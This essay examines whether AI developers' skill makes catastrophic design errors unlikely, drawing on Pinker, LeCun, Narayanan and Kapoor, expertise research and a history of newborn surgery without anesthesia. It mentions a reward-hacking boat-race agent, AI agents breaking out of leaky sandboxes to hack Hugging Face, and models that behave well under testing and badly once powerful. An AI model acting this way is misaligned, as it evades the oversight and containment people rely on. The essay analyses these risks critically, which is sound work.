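# Is the competence of AI developers good evidence against catastrophic design errors?

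## The argument that capable builders will not make a fatal mistake

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some researchers and executives, including people inside those companies, think a future model could cause a disaster through a flaw that its makers never intended. A common reply, the competence argument, is that developers skilled enough to build very powerful AI will not make a catastrophic mistake in designing it. The argument has well-known defenders, and it appeals to most people's belief that skilled designers make safe products, as they do with airliners.

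### How developers build a model, and what can go wrong

Engineers write the training procedure for a modern AI model rather than writing the model itself line by line. The procedure sets the model's parameters, the huge collection of adjustable numbers that determines what the model does. Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A second stage shapes their behavior. The computer scientist Yann LeCun describes this stage in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. The model produces many outputs, and people rate them, or a computer checks them if they are programs or mathematical proofs. The procedure then adjusts the parameters so that good outputs score higher and bad ones lower. LeCun adds that developers can do this only for the more common questions. There are endlessly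 many unusual questions, and a model that seemed brilliant may suddenly look stupid when asked one.

The scoring rule, which researchers call a reward function, marks which behavior the model should repeat. It can reward the wrong behavior even when the code has no bugs. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Developers cannot read a model's aims directly from its parameters, so they also look for them in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

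A design error is a flaw in how a system is built, trained or tested that its makers did not intend. Deliberate misuse by a criminal or a government is a separate problem. The health-records company Epic made such an error in a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made its predictions look accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, where the tool had to warn doctors before they acted, it missed two thirds of the cases.

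Epic's error was serious, but hospitals could notice it and change course. Engineering has usually improved by trial and error. A catastrophic error would rule this out because it causes harm so large or lasting that society cannot recover and try again.

### What the argument's defenders say

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Pinker criticizes scenarios in which a machine follows an order too literally. Its owners ask it to maintain the water level behind a dam and it floods a town, or they ask for paper clips and it turns everything within reach, including human bodies, into paper clips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because the people in them are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything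 before they have tested it. He argues that actual engineers develop a technology in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety.

Pinker's evidence is the history of accidents. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This counts against the idea that engineers are careless by nature. But Pinker also explains that governments and engineers achieved the decline by using feedback from accident statistics, so the accidents came first. The decline measures how well societies learn from harms that they survive and can count. It is much weaker evidence about whether the first version of a dangerous machine will be safe.

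Pinker also argues that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains could hardly misunderstand what its owners meant, because interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that being smart is different from wanting something. If so, a model could understand what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded, so avoiding a catastrophic error would still depend on the makers.

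Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paper clips. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. They disagree partly about whether machines will become that powerful. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies by pointing out that each generation of models has done things Pinker thought unlikely, and that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The competence argument does not depend on who is right about this, because it assumes that such powerful machines are possible and concerns the people who would build them.

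LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made this argument for a decade. In a 2016 Facebook post he wrote that a robot takeover would require a combination of "many stupid engineering mistakes", very bad design and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. LeCun labeled the post not really serious, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, takes that label to cover only the closing suggestion that a specialized AI could hunt down a rogue one, and treats the rest as LeCun's real view.

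The 2016 version gets its force from the word "many". If a disaster requires five mistakes, each with a one in ten chance, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. But if all five come from the same false belief, they happen together, and the chance is one in ten.

Muehlhauser, who once directed a research institute devoted to AI risk, objects that LeCun has the wrong mistake in mind. LeCun wrote that a takeover would need an AI designed to be malevolent. Muehlhauser knows nobody who worries about that, and says the worry is that designers will leave something out of the AI's objective. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Such an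 omission does not look stupid to the person who makes it, so it is a harder case for the competence argument than a car without brakes.

By 2023 LeCun was comparing AI to aircraft rather than cars. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports him saying that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said that people could switch off an AI running in a data center, and that developers who found a design unsafe would simply not build it. In an interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. TIME's editors inserted a note there saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that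 led to today's aviation safety. Like Pinker's statistics, the example shows skilled people correcting their errors after those errors had killed people.

LeCun's more recent statements clarify what he is confident about. At a July 2025 conference session, published by Digital Watch as *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as one's next jetliner is to blow up. He was describing a system that does not exist yet, which would pursue a set objective within guardrails it could not break and would be safe "by construction". He expected developers to reach human-level AI gradually, starting with something like a rat or a cat, which would give them time to work out the safety. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails he has in mind include subservience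 to humans and simple rules such as not running people over. He conceded at the conference that how to design or train them is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. In a Paris talk excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, which is how developers make today's language models behave. His jetliner comparison therefore does not apply to the models that companies are now training.

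LeCun went further in 2026. In July of that year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents did not worry him because they were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right, but his account seems to weaken the competence argument he defends. Preventable errors are reassuring only if developers prevent them, and on his account some of the most capable developers in the world had made an elementary design error.

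He has not changed his conclusion. At an event in Seoul eleven days later, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he dismissed doomsday security scenarios at a Paris trade fair the same year, arguing that email brought spam and scams, and people fixed those too.

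The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely much less on anyone's brilliance. Their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the safeguard is how organizations adopt new tools. A system has to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and they would never give it a larger job. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology, rather than a lucky accident.

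Their version of the argument is the most careful, partly because they supply much of the evidence against a naive reading of it. That evidence includes the Epic case and the early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. They also note that the pressure to fix a product weakens when people cannot trace a harm to its source. Investigators can trace a plane crash to the manufacturer fairly quickly, but researchers still dispute what social media does to its users.

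They also consider a system that behaves well during tests and badly once it has gained power, which would defeat a staircase of ever more important jobs. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and keeping further defenses outside the model. Whether those methods work well enough is a factual question, and much of the institutional version of the argument depends on the answer. The staircase also controls only what a system may do once somebody adopts it, and the agents that reached Hugging Face were supposed to be in a sandbox.

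### Avoiding the error, finding it, and stopping

These versions conflate three claims. The first is that developers will not make the error at all, as LeCun's phrase "stupid engineering mistakes" implies. The second is that they may make it but will find it in testing or in minor uses. Pinker's remarks about testing and nearly everything in Narayanan and Kapoor belong here. The third is that developers will stop once they see danger. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is "Don't build one", and LeCun said much the same in 2023.

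A little arithmetic shows how the claims depend on one another. Let *e* be the chance that developers make an error that would be catastrophic if it stayed in place. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of such errors that they find before harm occurs, and *s* the chance that, having found one, they stop or repair it. The chance of catastrophe is then

*e* × (1 − *d* × *s*).

If *e* is close to zero, the risk is low whatever *d* and *s* are. Otherwise *d* and *s* both have to be high, because finding an error does no good if work continues regardless. As a hypothetical example, if developers have a 20 percent chance of making the error, a 90 percent chance of finding it, and a 90 percent chance of stopping once they find it, the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent. If they stop only half the time, it rises to 11 percent, even though their tests are as good as before.

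Written out in full, the competence argument needs five premises:

1. Only highly skilled people can build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. History cannot test this, since nobody has built such a system, but both sides mostly accept it.
2. People with that much skill rarely make serious design errors in their own field. A historical record can test this, by showing how often whole communities of experts got something important wrong.
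3. When they do make such an error, tests or small-scale use will reveal it before it does great harm. A record can test this as well. It shows how long errors lasted, and who found them.
4. Once they have evidence of danger, they stop or change course. The test here is the delay between the evidence and the change.
5. AI development is similar enough to the fields where premises 2 to 4 have held. No record settles this alone, because it is a judgment about which past cases make a fair comparison.

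The conclusion is that a catastrophic design error is very unlikely. A historical record can show whether skill alone is enough to make premises 2, 3 and 4 true or whether they also require something else, but it is not enough to estimate how unlikely such an error is.

### Why medicine is a useful test

Medicine is a favorable case for the competence argument. Medical schools choose their students carefully and train them for years. Most doctors want their patients to get well, and they often see the results of a treatment within days. If a harmful practice still lasted for decades among such people, stupidity, malice and distance from the results are unlikely to explain it.

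Medicine's mistakes are also unusually well documented. Researchers later tested whether many accepted treatments helped, so they can say with some confidence which ones did harm. LeCun pointed to this kind of testing in 2025. When the moderator objected that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all, he answered that an AI system for medical diagnosis has to go through something like a clinical trial.

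The relevant medical mistakes are harmful treatments that were once part of the standard of care, meaning what the profession expected of a competent doctor at the time. Colleagues can recognize a tired surgeon's slip, but a doctor who gave one of these treatments was doing the job well by every measure they had. Treating patients and training models differ in other ways, but a design error shared by a whole field of AI developers would also look like good work to them.

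## When skill is evidence that an error is absent

Both sides of this dispute agree that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models, employ very skilled people. How much that should reassure anyone is a question of probability, usually assessed with a likelihood ratio.

### What skill can tell apart

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one possibility over another. Suppose a town wants to know whether an old bridge is sound, and learns that a qualified engineer designed it. The ratio is the probability of that evidence if the bridge is sound, divided by its probability if the bridge is unsound. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

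odds after = odds before × P(evidence | sound) / P(evidence | unsound).

Suppose qualified engineers designed 90 percent of the region's sound bridges and 30 percent of its unsound ones, a ratio of 3. If the town began with odds of 4 to 1 that the bridge was sound, learning that a qualified engineer designed it raises the odds to 12 to 1 and lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Skill is good evidence here because amateurs designed many of the unsound bridges.

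Every company that can train a frontier model has excellent engineers, so the probability of finding them there is about 1 whether its project is safe or fatally flawed. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and learning that a company has excellent engineers leaves the odds of a fatal flaw about the same. The competence argument's first premise is that only highly skilled people can build such AI, but the truer that is, the less anyone can infer about a particular developer from the skill of its staff.

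This does not mean that the risk is high. All airline pilots are licensed, so a passenger cannot use the license to predict which flight will crash. Flying is still safe because licensed pilots very rarely crash, but passengers know this from decades of accident statistics, not from the license. The corresponding figure for AI would be how often highly competent groups make serious errors on problems of this kind. That figure depends heavily on which set of past cases is used, which statisticians call the reference class. For example, today's airliners and the first jets would give very different accident rates.

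Other evidence can distinguish among skilled developers. If sound systems pass an outside safety test 95 percent of the time and flawed ones pass it half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and lowers a 20 percent chance of a flaw to about 12 percent. But if flawed systems behave well whenever somebody tests them, they pass as often as sound ones, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of a flaw stays at 20 percent.

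### How errors survive checking

Building a model requires many design choices, such as what data it learns from, which behavior the reward function scores highly, which tests it has to pass, and how to contain it during those tests. Let *n* be the number of choices in which a serious error is possible, and let *e* now be the chance of an error in any one of them, rather than in the whole project. Let *d* again be the detection rate, and assume that developers repair every error they find.

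An error survives a given choice if the developers make it and then miss it, which has a chance of *e*(1 − *d*). The chance that the choice leaves no error behind is therefore 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). If the choices are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one error survives is what remains:

1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

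For fifty choices, the results are as follows.

| Chance of error in each choice | Detection rate | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | about 22% |
| 2.5% | 90% | about 12% |
| 5% | 99% | about 2.5% |
| 5% | 0% | about 92% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *e* or *d* for frontier AI, or knows how many of the choices matter, and an error that survives need not cause a catastrophe. Still, the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A team that gets 95 percent of its decisions right is very good by most standards, but it will make two or three serious errors in fifty decisions. Whether those errors do harm depends mostly on whether checks catch them. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 percent cuts the surviving errors to a tenth. The team would have to get 99.5 percent of its decisions right to achieve the same reduction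 through care alone.

If developers fix only nine in ten of the errors they find, the 22 percent in the top row becomes 38 percent.

The formula treats errors as independent, but real errors often are not, which can lower or raise the risk. If the fifty choices were all right or all wrong together, and the checks caught every error or none, the chance of a surviving error would be 5 percent times 10 percent, or 0.5 percent. A common cause lowers the risk here because a single error is enough for disaster, whereas in LeCun's picture it takes many.

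Dependence is dangerous when the people who check the work hold the same false belief as the people who did it. The detection rate for that error is then zero, however many reviewers look. Such a shared error is a mistake that all members of a field make for the same reason, so that checking one another does not reveal it. If *c* is the chance that the field has made one, the chance that some serious error survives becomes

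1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

With *c* at 10 percent, the 22 percent in the top row rises modestly, to 30 percent, but better checking now reduces the risk much less. A detection rate of 99 percent brings the risk down to 12 percent instead of 2.5 percent, and perfect detection of ordinary errors still leaves 10 percent. Review by colleagues cannot reduce the risk below *c*; only something outside the shared belief can, such as a result that contradicts it.

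Several companies are building frontier models, and a catastrophe would need only one of them to fail. If five developers each had an independent 22 percent chance of making a fatal error, the chance that at least one made it would be 71 percent. If careful checking cut the risk to 2.5 percent each for four of them, and the fifth stayed at 22 percent, the chance would be about 30 percent, with most of the risk coming from the fifth. The competence argument therefore has to hold for the least careful developer that can build such a system, and evidence that the best one is competent does not help much. If all five instead shared the same methods and the same errors, the chance would be 22 percent, but no developer could count on a rival to notice what it had missed.

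This applies less strongly because rivals can learn from one another's mishaps, as long as the early ones are survivable, and because some developers may never reach dangerous capabilities.

### When experts judge well

Psychologists used to debate whether expert judgment was any good. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus, emerging since the 1990s, that expertise exists but develops only under identifiable conditions.

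*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known statement of those conditions. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often professional intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition was superb. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the signs available to the expert indicate what will happen, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

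Their article is a synthesis of quite varied earlier studies. Klein and his colleagues had found that fire commanders usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads and adopt it if it seems to work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, they found that the nurses relied on some signs not yet in the medical literature.

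The evidence against experts is at least as strong. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, compared clinicians' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the remaining 65. In a fifteen-year study, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample various experiments needed. The statisticians relied on intuition and got it wrong, although they knew the rules for working it out.

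Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they were studying different kinds. Those who studied decisions mostly looked at fields that deal with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking looked at fields whose subject matter is stable, such as physics. Shanteau's review of the evidence put livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and grain inspectors among those who judge well, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who judge badly. The differences lie in how predictable the outcomes are, how much experience people get, how good the feedback is, and whether the thing they judge keeps changing. Greater intelligence is unlikely to explain why the first group judges better.

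Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman learned this as an army psychologist assessing candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, and stayed sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

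AI developers probably have fractionated expertise of this kind. They have practiced on many models, and they get quick, numerical feedback on whether a change in training has made a model better at mathematics or programming, so they can become skilled at making such improvements. It is harder to become skilled at ensuring that a much more capable model will do what its makers intended in situations they never tested. Models change from one generation to the next, the task involves predicting behavior, and the decisive feedback might arrive only once. Developers have real skill at producing impressive models, but this is weak evidence that they are skilled at this other task.

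Kahneman and Klein report that engineers and weather forecasters tend to know where their competence stops and refuse to judge matters beyond it. They attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so the finding is a reason to trust AI developers where they work under the same conditions.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His standard example, from the physician and writer Lewis Thomas, is a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients. Each success made him more certain, and more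 experience would only have made things worse. Hogarth writes in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002) that people in wicked environments can learn to have confidence in responses that are quite inaccurate.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains such errors as a mismatch between the setting in which people learn and the setting in which they use what they learned. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done. Similarly, a doctor who treats every patient never sees how they would have done without the treatment. People also face a mismatch when they predict beyond the range of their past data, as developers do when they reason from today's models to much stronger ones. When the mismatch is systematic, collecting more of the same data may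 not help. A catastrophic error is an extreme case of missing data, because no developer can have learned from one.

Hogarth and colleagues' framework is mostly conceptual, and the typhoid doctor is an anecdote, but they also cite experiments in which they deliberately made the environment kind. People who could watch simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. This is encouraging for improving AI testing, because developers can also create feedback deliberately, provided that what they simulate resembles the situation they are worried about.

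This research concerns intuition, but engineers also calculate, run experiments and review one another's work, which is a good reason to expect a higher detection rate from them than from stockbrokers. Analysis can still fail, however. Hogarth describes the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that intuition is rarely exactly right but rarely far off, whereas analysis is often exactly right but occasionally spectacularly wrong, as when somebody misplaces a decimal point. People also make errors in deliberate reasoning when they do not know the correct rule for the task, and nobody yet has an established rule for making a superhuman system safe.

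Kahneman and Klein note that doubts and objections tend to disappear gradually as an organization commits itself to a major plan, so errors are less likely to be caught when catching them matters most. Klein's remedy is the "premortem", in which members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why.

### What developers expect themselves

Anyone who trusts developers because they understand AI better than outsiders should also consider how dangerous they think it is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger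 added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so the estimate mainly concerns future systems.

Researchers who have worked at other leading companies have said similar things. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives about 50 percent, with no time limit, for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70 percent within three years for Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Paul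 Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, gave no percentage, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

People who speak up about extinction may not be typical of the field, so surveys are a useful check. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, from 1,321 replies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey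 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That is an opinion about policy rather than a probability, but it is hard to reconcile with a field that is sure of its own competence.

There are good reasons not to take these figures too literally. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought they presupposed an existential threat. The estimates also measure different things. Amodei's "really, really badly" need not mean extinction, and many of the figures include deliberate misuse as well as design errors. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within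 a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but in *Making Sense of the Death Race* they quote Legg's remark and call such numbers "ultimately just researchers' guesses".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from below 0.01 percent, for LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Someone who gives LeCun's figure nine times as much weight as an estimate of 10 percent still ends up at about 1 percent, which is at least a hundred times LeCun's figure. Someone who defers to experts can therefore conclude that the risk is negligible only if they are almost certain that LeCun is right and the worried developers are wrong. Skill can't justify that certainty, because both sides have it.

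High estimates can coexist with optimism. In January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. By September he was saying "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

The best reply to this comes from research on expertise. Predicting the long-run effects of a new technology looks much more like political forecasting than like chess, so there is little reason to think that AI developers are good at it. Their estimates could be far too high or far too low. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to the estimate of a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of trouble at 20 percent, whereas a veteran could base the figure on past projects. A defender of the competence argument can therefore say, without contradiction, that developers are excellent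 builders and poor forecasters, but must then set aside their assurances as well as their warnings. The case for trusting developers would have to rest on how often people of comparable skill have made serious errors on comparable problems.

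## Medical practices protected by a false theory

Doctors have sometimes harmed patients for decades while correctly applying a theory that was wrong. They operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, removed more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, and irradiated healthy glands in infants' chests. The competence argument depends on tests or everyday use revealing a serious error before it does great harm. Yet most doctors who used these treatments did not see the error, even after large numbers of patients had received them. These cases show how a skilled profession can miss a serious error, though a few known failures are not enough to estimate how often medicine goes wrong.

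### Surgery on newborns with little or no anesthesia

*In 1985, A Newborn Underwent Heart Surgery Without Pain Relief* (Felton, 2025) quotes a surgeon who argued in 1656 that a newborn's skin must be even more tender than an old person's, and that a premature baby must suffer twice as much. Felton draws on a 2013 history by the psychologists Elissa Rodkey and Rebecca Pillai Riddell, who trace the later view that newborns are insensitive to pain partly to Charles Darwin. Darwin grouped infants with animals as creatures whose emotional expressions were reflexes reinforced by habit, which would make a baby's cry a poor guide to what the baby felt.

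Anatomy seemed to support him, because many of a newborn's nerves do not yet have their full coating of myelin, the fatty layer that speeds up nerve signals. *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, a textbook chapter, explains that a scientist named Flechsig thought the parts of the nervous system missing myelin could not yet function. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review first published in 1987 (Anand and Hickey, 1988), lists two further arguments. One was that newborns might not remember pain, so they could not interpret it as adults do. The other was that insensitivity to pain would protect a baby during birth. These arguments were all plausible, and people could accept them without checking how babies fared during surgery.

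In 1873 Alfred Genzmer reported experiments in which he pricked nearly 60 infants with pins. He pricked premature babies on the nose, upper lip and hands until they bled, and saw no sign of discomfort. Rodkey and Pillai Riddell note that the babies' eyes sometimes grew wetter, which Genzmer dismissed as unrelated.

Chamberlain (1999), in *Babies Don't Feel Pain*, describes many later experiments. Chamberlain is a partisan source, a psychologist who believes that people can remember being born, but his account of what the researchers did is detailed. In 1917 Mary Blanton, at Johns Hopkins University, watched doctors take blood from newborns' big toes and saw the babies immediately bring up the other foot to push against the ankle. In the 1920s and 1930s researchers in Chicago stuck needles into newborns' cheeks, thighs and calves. The babies reacted more readily each day up to the twelfth,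 which suggested that newborns start out rather insensitive. But all the mothers had received anesthetic drugs during labor, and the researchers did not account for the drugs' effects on the babies.

The psychologist Myrtle McGraw published the most influential study in 1941. She pricked 75 children with a blunt safety pin at intervals from birth to the age of four, ten times each on the head, trunk, arms and legs, and made about 2,000 observations. Some babies a few hours or days old did not respond. Most cried and moved their whole bodies, and some pulled back the limb. McGraw concluded that newborns have a weak sense of pain for the first week to ten days, and that they cannot tell where a pain comes from because the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, is too immature. She too overlooked the drugs given to the mothers.

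McGraw's observations were careful, but they fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, since most of the babies cried when she pricked them. A pinprick is also a poor model of an operation. Gizmodo quotes the pediatrician Kanwaljeet Anand, whose research later changed the field, as saying that many people failed to see that a pinprick is a minor injury and may not damage tissue at all. McGraw's conclusion entered the medical textbooks anyway. When another team pricked 124 newborns around the knee in 1974, every baby gave what the researchers called a complete response within six pricks, usually with a grimace or a cry.

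Doctors also had good reason to fear anesthetics. The older drugs for deep anesthesia often caused heart and breathing problems in infants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Deep Anaesthesia Safe For Infants*. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, states that many clinicians who withheld adequate pain relief in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that newborns were insensitive to pain.

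The fear and the theory reinforced each other. Doctors weigh a drug's danger against its benefit. If they believe the patient feels nothing, the benefit seems close to zero, so even a small danger is enough reason not to use the drug, and nobody has much reason to look for a safer one. A safer drug was available by 1981, when Robinson and Gregory showed that premature babies could safely have surgery under fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. Anand and Hickey point out that even Robinson and Gregory justified the technique by "philosophic objections" and gave no physiological reason for it.

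Surgeons still needed their patients not to move, so anesthesiologists gave muscle relaxants such as pancuronium or curare, which paralyze the body but do not relieve pain. A paralyzed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away, so the operating team lost the signs that might have made them doubt the theory. Deaths were unlikely to make them doubt it either, because very sick newborns often died anyway. At one American hospital, 72 of 169 babies under a month old died after palliative heart operations between 1960 and 1979.

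Jeffrey Lawson was born in the Washington area in February 1985, at 26 weeks, weighing 680 grams. He needed an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth but often stays open in premature babies. Surgeons cut his chest open from breastbone to backbone and pried his ribs apart. He was awake, and the anesthesiologist had given him only pancuronium, which paralyzes muscles but does not relieve pain. He died five weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned how the operation had been done only after his death. The anesthesiologist told her, "It has never been shown that premature babies have pain."

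That answer followed what experts taught. Chamberlain quotes a 1982 text saying that surgeons could safely perform this operation with oxygen and pancuronium "as the sole agents". The answer also treats a lack of evidence of pain as evidence that there was none, an error that Marginal Revolution's *What Did We Learn From Torturing Babies?* identifies. Jill Lawson later wrote that she would never have believed a doctor, however senior, who told her infants don't feel pain, and asked what made her different from the thousands of physicians who did believe it. Part of the difference must be that nobody had taught her a reason to disregard crying.

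But practice varied a great deal, and the popular claim that doctors everywhere thought babies felt nothing is too strong. Anand and Hickey say that textbooks of pediatric anesthesia advised against giving newborns minimal or no anesthesia. Some hospitals reported twenty years of successful anesthesia in infants. In 1860 the British surgeon John Cooper Forster opened a textbook on children's surgery with a chapter praising chloroform, according to *The Child Surgical Patient in the Early Twentieth Century*, though he was writing about children in general, not newborns in particular. Nobody knows how many babies had surgery without adequate pain relief. The best single figure is for the type of operation Jeffrey Lawson had. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1980s report that 77 percent of newborns who had that operation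 received muscle relaxants either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anesthetic gas.

### The trials of stronger anesthesia

Anand began measuring how newborns' bodies respond to surgery as a doctoral student at Oxford. He took blood before and after operations and measured stress hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol, along with sugar, fats and other substances the body releases under stress. Anand (1985), in *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn infant*, started with 29 babies. Their response was larger than an adult's but much shorter, and it varied with the anesthetic they received. In an interview for Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*, Anand recalled his surprise that the response was three times as large as an adult's.

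He then ran three randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups differ only in treatment. The best known is Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987), *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*. Sixteen premature babies had the operation on the ductus arteriosus. All received nitrous oxide and curare, and eight also received fentanyl. The eight without fentanyl had much larger rises in stress hormones and blood sugar. Two and three days later they were still breaking down more muscle protein, and they had more complications affecting circulation and metabolism. Yuki and colleagues add that the babies given fentanyl needed less ventilator support afterward.

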